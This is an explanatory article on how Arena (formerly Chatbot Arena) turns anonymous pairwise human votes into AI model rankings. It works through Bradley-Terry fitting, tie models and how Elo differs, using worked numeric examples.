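# Ranking AI Models from Pairwise Human Votes with Bradley-Terry and Elo

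## What is being ranked, and who is voting?

Pairwise ranking compares AI models by showing people two models' replies to the same prompt, the text a user types, and asking which they prefer. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Thousands of people vote on different prompts and pairs of models, and a statistical method turns their votes into a score for each model and a ranked list. The two main methods are the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and Elo, which Arpad Elo developed for rating chess players. Bradley-Terry estimates all the scores together from all the votes, while Elo updates two competitors' scores after each result.

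The best-known ranking of this kind is on Arena, a free website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), written by the researchers who built the site, describes how it works and its first nine months of votes.

### One battle

Suppose a visitor wants to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. She types the request in her own words. Chiang and colleagues chose not to supply set questions because they wanted prompts close to what people really use chatbots for. Arena draws two models and shows their letters side by side, labelled A and B, without the models' names. Letter A is short and firm, while letter B is longer and discusses her rights as a tenant. In the interface that Chiang and colleagues describe, she can vote for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both are bad".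 If she can't decide, she can ask for a revision and keep chatting with the same two models. The average conversation in January 2024 had 1.3 turns. After she votes, the site reveals both names and draws new models for her next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

In a battle, a person sees two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and then votes. The basic ranking uses only which two models were compared and how the person voted. The voter's reason for preferring one answer, if they had a clear one, is not recorded.

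The anonymity matters because people's opinions about companies could influence their votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the rankings. A voter could still ask the two models who made them, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that included the name of a model or company.

Arena also lets people chat directly with a single model of their choice, and in March 2026 it began converting 10% of those sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. The votes have counted towards the text leaderboard since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Unlike ordinary battles, these start partway through a conversation, skew towards coding and harder prompts, and let users skip the vote, in which case Arena discards the battle. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the model on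 the left, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena now estimates both effects in its Bradley-Terry calculation to remove them from the scores.

### Why pairs and not marks

Voters compare two answers rather than marking each one out of ten. One voter's 6 is another voter's 8, so a model's average mark would depend on which voters it happened to get. Chiang and colleagues give this as their reason for using pairs, since it is hard to hold so many users to the same grading rubric. In a battle, the same person judges both answers at the same sitting, so a voter who marks harshly does so for both answers, and this doesn't affect which one she prefers.

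There is also no answer key to mark against, because a letter to a landlord has no right answer in the way a multiple-choice mathematics question does. Questions from fixed tests can leak into the text that developers train models on, after which a high mark may only reflect memory. Fresh prompts from users help with this. In a June 2025 post, Arena said that around 70% of prompts each month were fresh and concluded that no model could plan for what it would face. That conclusion seems too strong, since developers can still prepare models for familiar kinds of request, such as letters to landlords, but memorising the answers would certainly be harder.

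Because voters compare pairs, a vote doesn't show how good either answer was. Letter A might have been excellent, or just less bad than the other. "Both are bad" is the only absolute judgement voters can make, and it's not obvious how a ranking should use it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of 128,287 comparisons, codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and "both bad" as 0, even though neither model wins when both are bad.

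Ties are also hard to interpret. A voter might press "tie" because the two models are equally good, or because the prompt was so easy that nearly any model would have managed it. The standard set-up adjusts both models' ratings after a draw, as if it were evidence about their relative quality. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question this practice in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*.

### The trouble with counting wins

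Raw win rate, a model's wins divided by its battles, is the simplest way to rank the models, but it misleads whenever they face opponents of different strength. This invented example has four models and 700 battles, with no ties. Each row gives a model's wins against each opponent.

| Model | Against Ash | Against Birch | Against Cedar | Against Dogwood | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | – | 200 of 300 | – | – | 67% |
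| Birch | 100 of 300 | – | 60 of 100 | – | 40% |
| Cedar | – | 40 of 100 | – | 240 of 300 | 70% |
| Dogwood | – | – | 60 of 300 | – | 20% |

Cedar has the highest win rate, at 70%, but it lost to Birch 40 to 60, and Birch lost to Ash by two to one. Cedar's rate is high because it had 300 battles against Dogwood, the weakest of the four models, while Birch mostly faced Ash. A reader comparing the rows would rank Ash first, Birch second and Cedar third, but would need to know which models played each other to do so.

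Even in its first year, Arena drew its pairs unevenly. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar strength, because those pairs are the hardest to rank. This policy is sensible, but it makes the raw win rate a poor measure of strength. A model that faces only models as strong as itself will win about half its battles, whether it ranks near the top or the bottom.

A better method has to account for the strength of the opponents, which seems circular at first because that strength is also unknown. It also has to place Ash relative to Cedar, although the two were never compared directly. The only evidence is how each did against Birch, so the method needs a rule for combining those two results.

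### Probability, odds, score and rank

The win probability is the chance that a voter prefers one model to another. Ash won 200 of its 300 battles with Birch, so its estimated win probability against Birch is two thirds. A win matrix is a table of these probabilities for every pair of models. The matrix for these four models would have gaps because voters have compared only three of the six possible pairs.

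Odds express the same fact as a ratio, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A two-thirds chance of winning gives Ash odds of 2 to 1 over Birch. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.69 for Ash and −0.69 for Birch. An even match has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Log-odds are useful because they have no upper or lower limit, whereas probabilities stop at 0 and 1 and can't be sensibly added across pairs. The Bradley-Terry model therefore sets the log-odds for each pair equal to the difference between two scores.

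A score is the number that a ranking method assigns to a model. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every model's score would not change the predicted outcome of any comparison. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models with a higher score, so two models tied for the highest score both have rank 1.

Ranks don't show the size of the gaps between models, which can be tiny. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. Arena's scores are in Elo points, a scale on which a gap of 400 means odds of 10 to 1. A gap of 7 gives the leader a win probability of about 51%. The model in tenth place, Claude Opus 4.7 in its "High" setting, had 1,501 points, and the leader should win about 54% of battles against it. The difference becomes plain only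 far down the list. The leader should win about 78% of battles against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points. These percentages don't account for error in the scores.

### The site and its voters

Chatbot Arena began as a research project by doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, and collected its first votes in April 2023. By January 2024 it had around 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users on some 50 models. In September 2024 it moved from its parent research group's website to a new site (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It became a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in spring 2025, when it had about a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. By January 2026 LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

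The company makes its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other firms, and it has kept growing. In *$100M in eight months*, from June 2026, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. The text leaderboard uses far fewer votes, 9,241,799 on 427 models as of 22 November. Much of the difference is presumably due to Arena's separate leaderboards for images, video, web development and other tasks, and some votes don't count towards any leaderboard.

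Nobody selects Arena's voters, who come for free access to models that would otherwise cost money and can choose whether to vote. Most voted only a few times, at least in the early data, and the January 2024 figures work out at 2.7 votes per user. Anthropic's HH dataset, an earlier collection of human preferences that Chiang and colleagues use as a comparison, came from 143 people who produced about 2,400 conversations each. Arena instead relies on a very large crowd of occasional voters. Chiang and colleagues report that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which suggests that the voters weren't careless but doesn't show that they are typical of any other group.

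The voters' questions give some idea of who they are. In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. In November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 3,086,586 text votes, a third of the total, under "Software & IT Services", although the leaderboard's heading is about which model is best at everyday chat. This suggests that many voters are programmers, or at least that many questions are about programming.

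Other arenas have made different choices. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a leaderboard that showed between about 7,400 and 23,800 votes per model in March 2026. TTS Arena ranks synthetic speech. Its voters listen to two anonymous voices reading the same line and pick the one that sounds more human. Its rules, described in *Voting*, are stricter than Arena's. Voters must sign in with an account at least 30 days old and listen to enough of each clip before they can vote, and they have no tie button. They may type their own line, but a vote changes the public ratings only if the line came unchanged from the site's pool of prompts. This gives TTS Arena more control over what voters compare, but loses some of the variety that Chiang and colleagues wanted from an empty prompt box.

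Turning any of these collections of votes into one ranked list requires four assumptions. The first is that a single scale is enough, so one number per model predicts how it will fare against every other. The second is transitivity: if voters usually prefer Ash to Birch and Birch to Cedar, they will usually prefer Ash to Cedar, a pair with no votes in the invented table. A single scale implies transitivity but not the reverse, because the order of the models can be consistent even when the sizes of the gaps between them are not. The third is rater homogeneity, which means that all votes on a pair follow the same win probability, whoever votes and whatever the prompt. This treats the tenant with the broken boiler as interchangeable with a programmer hunting for a bug. The fourth is fair sampling, which requires that the battles behind the scores fairly represent the comparison people take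 the ranking to make, with no model gaining from the choice of its opponents, its prompts, its voters or the versions of it that its developer entered.

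## How does the Bradley-Terry model turn votes into scores?

The Bradley-Terry model combines results by multiplying odds. In the invented table, Ash beat Birch at odds of 2 to 1, and Birch beat Cedar at odds of 3 to 2. Multiplying the two gives 3 to 1, so Ash should win 75% of its battles against Cedar.

### Strengths, scores and Elo points

Bradley-Terry gives each AI model i a strength pᵢ, which is a positive number. The probability that voters prefer model i to model j is i's share of their combined strength:

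P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Suppose Dogwood has a strength of 1. Cedar beat Dogwood 240 to 60, so Cedar's strength is 4. Birch's odds of beating Cedar are 3 to 2, so its strength is 6. Ash's odds of beating Birch are 2 to 1, so its strength is 12. The formula then gives Ash a 12/18 chance of beating Birch, which is the two thirds in the table, and a 12/16 chance of beating Cedar. Doubling all four strengths would leave these fractions unchanged.

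A model's score is the natural logarithm of its strength, sᵢ = ln pᵢ. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, and the formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any score difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The log-odds that i beats j are sᵢ − sⱼ.

In Elo points, the gap between two models is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so one unit of natural log-odds is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 points.

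| Gap in Elo points | Odds | Win probability of the higher-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

### Predicting a battle that never happened

If model A beats model B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats model C in 60 of 100, the odds in each pairing are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, which puts A 70.4 Elo points above B and 141 points above C. The odds that A beats C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a win probability of 69%.

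Adding percentages would have given almost the same answer here, since 50% plus two steps of 10 percentage points is 70%. But if each model had won 90 of its 100 battles, adding would give 130%. Multiplying the odds, 9 to 1 by 9 to 1, gives 81 to 1, or 98.8%.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe Jech's 1983 argument for multiplying odds. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.6, and we use these results to compare A with C. If A beats B and B beats C, A gets the win, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If both results go the other way, C gets the win, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Jech ignores the other combinations because they don't settle the comparison. The odds for A are therefore 0.36 to 0.16, or 2.25 to 1 again. Jech called this the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete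 tournament. Hamilton and colleagues find that "a little bold", and they seem right, because the argument doesn't show that A's actual battles with C would come out this way. Voters might like something about C that B's results don't reveal.

### Choosing the scores that fit best

In the example so far, the results form a chain and the scores reproduce them exactly. That rarely happens once more pairs have been compared. Suppose A and C have 100 battles and A wins 75 of them, not the predicted 69. No three scores can give win probabilities of 60%, 60% and 75% for these pairs, so the fitted scores can only approximate the results.

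Bradley-Terry chooses the scores under which the observed votes are most probable, an approach called maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a set of scores is the product of the probabilities that those scores assign to every vote, on the assumption that votes are independent. Products of thousands of probabilities are minute, so statisticians work with the logarithm:

log-likelihood = sum over all i and j of wᵢⱼ × ln P(i beats j)

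Here wᵢⱼ is the number of battles that i won against j. For the original 200 battles, before A met C, equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning each battle, and the log-likelihood is −138.6. Gaps of 70 points raise it to −134.6, which makes the observed votes about 56 times as probable as equal scores do. Gaps of 200 points lower it to −147.1, because a model that far ahead would be unlikely to lose 40 of 100 battles.

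At the maximum, a small change in any one score no longer improves the fit. Calculus turns this into a simple condition. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a model's score equals its observed wins minus its expected wins, so at the maximum the two are equal for every model:

observed wins of i = sum over j of Nᵢⱼ × P(i beats j)

where Nᵢⱼ is the number of battles between i and j.

Including the 100 battles between A and C widens the best-fitting gaps from 70 to 86 points each. The scores now predict that A wins 62.1 of 100 battles against B and 72.9 of 100 against C. A actually won 60 and 75, so each prediction is off by about two battles, but the predicted and actual totals are both 135. The predicted totals for B and C also match their actual totals.

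Once the number of battles between each pair is fixed, the fit uses only each model's total wins. Hamilton and colleagues trace this property to work by Bühlmann and Huber in 1963. Reversing the direction of a cycle therefore doesn't change the scores, because every model's total stays the same. The scores also depend on how often each model faced each opponent, so the fit is not the same as ranking models by their wins. In the invented table, Cedar had 280 wins, but under the fit 240 of them are expected from its 300 battles against Dogwood. A model that has won every battle has no finite best score, because at any finite score its expected wins are lower than its actual wins.

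### Computing the scores

The condition doesn't give the scores directly, because each model's expected wins depend on the other models' strengths. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes a method that starts with a guess at the strengths and improves it in rounds. In each round, the method multiplies each model's strength by the ratio of its observed wins to its expected wins.

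For the original 200 battles, A, B and C all start at a strength of 1, which gives expected wins of 50 for A, 100 for B and 50 for C. The actual wins are 60, 100 and 40, so the new strengths are 1.2, 1 and 0.8. A second round gives 1.32, 0.99 and 0.72. The implied chance that A beats C rises from 50% to 60%, 65% and 67% over the first three rounds, and further rounds bring it to 69%. The strengths stop changing when every model's expected wins equal its actual wins.

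"MM" stands for minorization–maximization. In each round, the method replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current strengths and is never greater than it elsewhere. It then moves to the strengths that maximize the simpler function, which ensures that the log-likelihood never decreases. Hunter shows that the method reaches the best-fitting scores from any starting point, if finite ones exist.

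Each round takes little computation, but there can be hundreds of them. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) found that the speed depends heavily on how well the battles connect the models to one another. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2023) gives a different update that reaches the same scores, in some cases over a hundred times faster. This update weights each of a model's wins by the chance that it would lose that battle, and each loss by the chance that it would win. It then multiplies the model's strength by the win total divided by the loss total. If it updates A, B and C in turn, it reaches the exact answer in the second round.

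Ordinary statistical software can also fit the model, because Bradley-Terry is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle becomes a row with one column per model. The row has 1 in the column of the model on the left, −1 in the column of the model on the right and 0 elsewhere. The regression predicts whether the left-hand model won, and its estimated coefficients are the scores. Hunter notes that a constant term measures home advantage in sport. On an arena, it would measure voters' preference for the answer on the left.

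Chiang and colleagues calculate Arena's scores this way, fixing one model's score at zero as a reference point for the others. They minimise cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error that is lowest where the likelihood is highest. Arena had previously published Elo scores, but they switched to Bradley-Terry because they considered it better for statistical estimation.

### From Thurstone to Bradley and Terry

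The idea of recovering a scale from comparisons predates the Bradley-Terry formula. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a "law of comparative judgment" for experiments in which people compared pairs of objects, such as weights or samples of handwriting. He assumed that the sensation an object produces varies in strength from one occasion to the next around a typical value, and that a person comparing two objects picks whichever produces the stronger sensation at that moment. The object with the lower typical value therefore sometimes wins.

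In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, the sensations vary independently, each following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. The win probability still depends only on the difference between two scores, but it follows a normal curve instead of a logistic one. From the same two results of 60 wins in 100, the normal curve predicts that A beats C 69.4% of the time, only slightly more than the 69.2% that Bradley-Terry predicts.

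The curves differ more when one model is much stronger. If A beats B in 90 of 100 battles and B beats C in 90 of 100, the normal curve predicts that C will beat A about once in 190 battles, while Bradley-Terry predicts once in 82. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually fit real data about equally well. They also credit Thompson and Singh (1967) with showing that replacing Thurstone's bell curve with a suitable "extreme value" distribution gives exactly the Bradley-Terry model. A leaderboard of closely matched models would look much the same under either curve, and Bradley-Terry is easier to compute.

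The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1929, in work on chess tournaments. He also found the iterative method that Hunter later placed in a wider family and extended to other models. Researchers did little with paired comparisons for the next quarter of a century. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it was named after them.

### When is the formula justified?

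The formula follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The axiom requires that the odds of a person choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. It applies to choices from sets of any size, not just pairs.

Suppose voters could see answers from A, B and C together and choose the best. The models' strengths are in the ratio 2.25 to 1.5 to 1, so the axiom gives them 47%, 32% and 21% of the votes. If C drops out, A and B share C's votes in the ratio they already had, and A gets 60%. In their proof, Hamilton and colleagues take each option's share of the votes from the full set as its strength. Under the axiom, an option's probability of winning in any smaller set is then its share of the total strength in that set. For a set of two, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

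A standard battle has only two answers, so its votes can't test what the axiom says about larger sets. For pairs, the axiom implies only that odds multiply, and this rule can fail even when voters' preferences are sensible. Suppose B's letters to landlords are copies of A's with spelling mistakes added, while C writes in a different style. Voters comparing A with B choose the clean letter 90% of the time. Against C, they choose by style, and A and B each win half their battles. The odds of A over B are 9 to 1 and those of B over C are even. Multiplying these odds, Bradley-Terry would predict that A beats C 90% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. If all three pairs had equal numbers of battles, the fitted scores would give A a 76% chance against B and a 64% chance against C, instead of the true 90% and 50%.

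Thurstone's general law can handle this case because it lets two sensations rise and fall together. If A and B produce nearly the same reaction in any given voter, a small difference in quality is enough to decide between them. The simple version treats the sensations as independent.

Luce expected the axiom to suit simple decisions. For complex choices that people make in stages, he thought the result would probably depend on how they grouped the options. Choosing between two long letters could well be that kind of choice, for example if a tenant first rejects any letter that gets the law wrong and only then considers tone. Using standard software doesn't avoid the issue because, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, every logistic regression on choices between separate options implicitly assumes Luce's rule.

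A weaker justification assumes less about voters. Chiang and colleagues define a model's true score as the one that would best fit the whole population of votes, and this definition works even if the formula is only an approximation. The scores are then the best summary that a single scale can give, but the prediction for a particular pair can still be wrong.

### What to do with ties

The formula so far does not allow for ties, which are common on Arena. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,374,996 Arena comparisons of 129 models, with data up to September 2024. Voters called a tie in 20.4% of these comparisons.

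The simplest way to handle ties, used in Arena's 2024 method, is to count each tie as half a win for each model. If A beats B 50 times, loses 30 times and ties 20 times, the result counts as 60 wins to 40. A result of 20 wins, no losses and 80 ties would also count as 60 to 40, although voters in that case could hardly tell the models apart and never preferred B. The half-win rule also doesn't predict how often two models will tie.

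Rao and Kupper proposed a model in 1967 that does predict ties. They imagined a judge who estimates the difference between two scores with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is below a threshold. With θ as a number above 1 that sets the threshold, the probability of a win is:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + θpⱼ)

The probability that j wins has the same form, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Davidson's 1970 model puts the probabilities that i wins, j wins or they tie in the ratio pᵢ : pⱼ : θ√(pᵢpⱼ). His θ is a different number that sets how common ties are. In both models, ties become rarer as the gap in scores grows, but at different rates. The table uses values of θ that make equally strong AI models tie 20% of the time.

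| Model of ties | Equal scores: win, tie, loss | 400 Elo points ahead: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper (θ = 1.5) | 40%, 20%, 40% | 87%, 7%, 6% |
| Davidson (θ = 0.5) | 40%, 20%, 40% | 79%, 13%, 8% |

Removing the ties under Davidson's model leaves the original Bradley-Terry odds, here 10 to 1. Under Rao and Kupper's model, it leaves odds of about 14 to 1, so the same score gap has a slightly different meaning in each model.

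Both models use a single θ for every pair, and Ameli and colleagues found that this predicted ties on Arena badly. Some pairs tie more often than their scores suggest, perhaps because their answers are alike. Estimating a separate θ for each of the 3,455 pairs that had been compared would risk fitting noise. Ameli and colleagues instead gave each AI model a short list of numbers describing its tendency to tie, and combined the lists of the two AI models in each pair to get that pair's θ.

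The paper measures the error by comparing the predicted and actual number of ties for each pair, giving more weight to pairs with more battles. With Rao and Kupper's single θ, the typical error was 103.5 ties per pair. It fell to 23.1 with ten numbers per model and to 16.8 with twenty. The paper describes the improvement as two orders of magnitude, which fits its results for each model's share of ties against all opponents, but for individual pairs the error fell by a factor of about six.

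Those figures come from the same votes that set the thresholds, and extra numbers nearly always improve that kind of fit. Ameli and colleagues also fitted the models to 90% of the data and tested them on the remaining 10%. In that test, the error in ties fell from 67.4 with a single θ to 32.1 with ten numbers per model, but rose to 66.4 with twenty, apparently because the longer lists had begun to fit noise.

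Even the gain from ten numbers depends on the measure. Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares predicted and observed probabilities, hardly changed on the held-out votes (3.16 before and 3.17 after, in hundredths). The divergence counted every pair equally in this test, so the gain seems to come mainly from pairs with many battles. An extension of Davidson's model with one extra number per AI model did better than the original on both measures, cutting the error in ties from 70.0 to 42.7 and the divergence from 3.28 to 2.76.

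Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 30 versions of the calculation, including plain Bradley-Terry with ties counted as half wins. For any two versions, at least 98% of the pairs of AI models came out in the same order, and the top models barely moved. The half-win rule is therefore adequate for ranking models on data like these, but it can't predict how often voters will call a tie.

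## How does Elo differ from Bradley-Terry?

Elo and Bradley-Terry use the same curve to turn a score gap into a win probability, but they compute the scores differently. Instead of fitting all the votes at once, Elo takes them one at a time, in order, and after each vote it adjusts the scores of the two models involved:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the win probability that the two old scores imply. Whoever runs the ranking chooses the constant K, which limits how far one vote can move a score.

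Suppose model A has 1,100 points, model B has 1,000 and K is 32. A vote between them changes only their two scores. The 100-point gap gives A an expected result of 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36, or 11.5 points, and B loses the same number. If B wins, the result is more surprising, so A loses 20.5 points to B. If they tie, A loses 4.5 points to B, because a tie counts as 0.5, which is below A's expected result.

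### One step per vote

The slope of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is observed wins minus expected wins. For a single vote, this is the result minus the expected result, which is the bracket in Elo's rule. Each Elo update therefore moves the two scores in the direction that makes the latest vote more probable. This is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, in which a program measures the error on one example, takes a small step to reduce it and goes on to the next. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) derives Elo's rule this way, with K as the step size. In units of log-odds, a K of 32 is a step size of 0.18.

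The Elo update is an exact gradient step only with the logistic curve. Elo originally used the normal curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) points out that his rule was not a true gradient step for that curve. Nearly everyone now uses the logistic version.

Bradley-Terry adjusts the scores until the slopes over all the votes sum to zero, while Elo takes one step per vote and never settles. Even if two equally strong models have the right scores, the next win raises one score and lowers the other by 16 points when K is 32. If the two models meet only each other, the gap between their scores varies around its true value with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of 174 × K, which is about 75 points for a K of 32 and 26 points for a K of 4. The gap between first and tenth place on the Arena leaderboard quoted earlier is also 26 points.

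With a constant K, Elo also gives recent votes more weight. A vote between these two models loses half its effect on the gap between their ratings over the next 60 battles if K is 4, and over the next seven if K is 32. A Bradley-Terry fit gives every vote the same weight, regardless of order.

Averaging Elo scores over many games can remove much of their fluctuation. In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) studied a version of Elo that caps the scores, assuming that game results follow the Bradley-Terry model. They proved upper limits on the scores' long-run bias and variance that are proportional to the step size. They also showed that a player's score, averaged over many games, comes close to the true score, with an error limit similar to those known for maximum likelihood.

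### Chess players and checkpoints

Giving recent results more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline, which makes old games poor evidence of current skill. Chiang and colleagues add that Elo doesn't need a central record of every game, since two players can update their scores from their current ones. They also note that the United States Chess Federation lowers K as a player completes more games, so newcomers' scores change faster than those of established players.

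A model checkpoint is a saved copy of a model whose internal numbers no longer change, so it doesn't improve with practice. An arena also keeps every vote, so giving older votes less weight only discards evidence.

Bradley-Terry assumes that each competitor stays the same, but the model behind a name can change. Arena had combined the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 under one entry, and separated them when it adopted Bradley-Terry. The March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which implies a 57% win probability for the older one. Chiang and colleagues were cautious about this result because the March version had left the site in June and had never been compared with the newer models, and the voters or their prompts might have changed since. They brought the March version back and collected 1,000 new votes, in which it still did well.

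### The same ten votes in two orders

Suppose A and B have ten battles, of which A wins six and B wins four. Both start at 1,000 points. The table shows A's lead over B in points after all ten votes.

| Order of the votes | Elo, K = 32 | Elo, K = 4 | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's six wins, then B's four | −6 | 7 | 70 |
| B's four wins, then A's six | 90 | 9 | 70 |

When K is 32 and A's wins come first, B finishes ahead despite losing most of the battles. By the time B starts winning, A leads by 154 points, so each of B's wins counts as an upset and moves the scores further than A's later wins did. A K of 4 nearly removes the order effect, but ten votes are then too few to bring the scores close to the best-fitting gap of 70 points. Putting all of one model's wins first is the most lopsided order, and a random shuffle would usually distort the scores less.

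The order of votes can affect Elo rankings even with a small K and many votes. The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) describes a demonstration from Arena's public notebook, where K is 4. Processing the votes in reverse changed the top model from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Testing Elo on simulated and human votes

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, tested how much these choices matter for language models. They simulated 1,000 votes between two models, A and B, as flips of a biased coin, with A's chance of winning set at 51%, 55% or 60% in the main tests. They then shuffled the same votes into up to 10,000 orders and recalculated the scores for each, starting both models at 1,400. In separate tests, they varied K from 1 to 64.

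Boubdir and colleagues found that Elo scores were stable in any vote order when one model's win rate was 60% or higher. Near 50%, the two models' scores kept crossing with a single order, and a larger K made this worse. Averaging the scores over about 100 orders removed most of the instability, and using more orders helped little.

They also simulated three models, A, B and C, where A battled B and B battled C, but A never battled C. A was always the strongest and C the weakest, so the correct ranking is A, B, C.

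| A's chance against B | B's chance against C | K = 1, average of 100 orders | K = 16, one order | K = 16, average of 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 75% | 51% | A, C, B | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 51% | 75% | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| 54% | 51% | A, B, C | A, C, B | A, B, C |

Boubdir and colleagues conclude from their simulation that Elo doesn't guarantee transitivity, which seems the wrong name for its failure to recover the right order. Elo gives each model one number, so its predictions are always transitive, and the simulation had no battles between A and C that could have contradicted them. The researchers suggest that the updates were too slow with a K of 1, and the second row fits that explanation. A took points from B quickly. C was nearly as strong as B, so its score should have fallen too, but C could lose points only in its own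 battles with B, and its score was still 19 points too high relative to B's after the last vote. Bradley-Terry doesn't have this lag, because it fits all the scores together.

Their human votes came from comparisons on 400 prompts, excluding ties. One model from Google's Flan family beat a smaller one by 64% to 36%, and its score was higher whatever the K or the order of the votes. Two models from the Dolly family split their votes 51% to 49%. Their ranking was volatile in a single run, but became stable with a small K and scores averaged over 100 orders. The stable ranking is still weak evidence that one model is better, because two equally good models could easily split up to 400 votes this way by chance, and shuffling the same votes adds no information about which is better.

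The paper recommends averaging over at least 100 orders of the votes, with a smaller K for closely matched models and a larger one where there is a clear winner. Bradley-Terry has no K, but Elo users must choose one, and this advice is hard to follow on a leaderboard that has both kinds of pair. It also requires some idea beforehand of how the models compare.

### Arena changes its method

Arena's first leaderboard, in May 2023, used Elo to rank nine models from 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B came first with 1,169 points. In the post that launched the site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wanted a method that could handle many models, place a new one after relatively few battles and put all the models in a single order. They thought Elo was promising on all three counts.

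The scores varied considerably. The team tried to find a K that would keep them stable while still letting new models rise quickly, and eventually settled on recalculating the scores for 1,000 shuffled orders of the votes. This gave consistent scores, but the confidence intervals, which are meant to show how far each score might be from the truth, came out too wide. The team had calculated them from the spread of the 1,000 results, so they described the uncertainty of a single Elo run, including the effect of its vote order.

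In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, Arena switched to Bradley-Terry. Chiang and colleagues report that the two methods gave very similar average scores and almost the same rankings. The confidence intervals improved because they now reflected how many votes a model had, so new models had wider ones. In a follow-up post, bryanyzhu notes that the Bradley-Terry intervals in Arena's notebook are narrow, while the Elo intervals overlap heavily. The switch mainly removed a source of noise unrelated to the models or the voters.

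Elo is still useful where competitors change or results must count immediately. Arena used an online version of its score in RedTeam Arena to rank models, target phrases and players together. This score never converges, which Arena describes as both its benefit and its drawback. Another option for changing competitors is whole-history rating, which bryanyzhu's follow-up recommends for long sporting careers. It uses all past results, as Bradley-Terry does, but also accounts for their dates and lets each player's strength change over time.

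### What am-ELO adds

Some later methods keep Elo's name but drop its updates. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, first replace the vote-by-vote rule with maximum likelihood and call the result m-ELO, which is Bradley-Terry under another name. Their main addition, am-ELO, gives each voter k an ability θₖ, which multiplies the score gap:

P(i beats j, according to voter k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

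A voter with a large ability θ nearly always prefers the higher-scoring model. A voter with θ near zero votes almost at random, and one with a negative θ tends to vote against the ranking. The method estimates the abilities and the scores together. Reversing the sign of every ability and every score would fit the votes equally well, so Liu and colleagues assume that most people vote responsibly and require the abilities to add up to 1.

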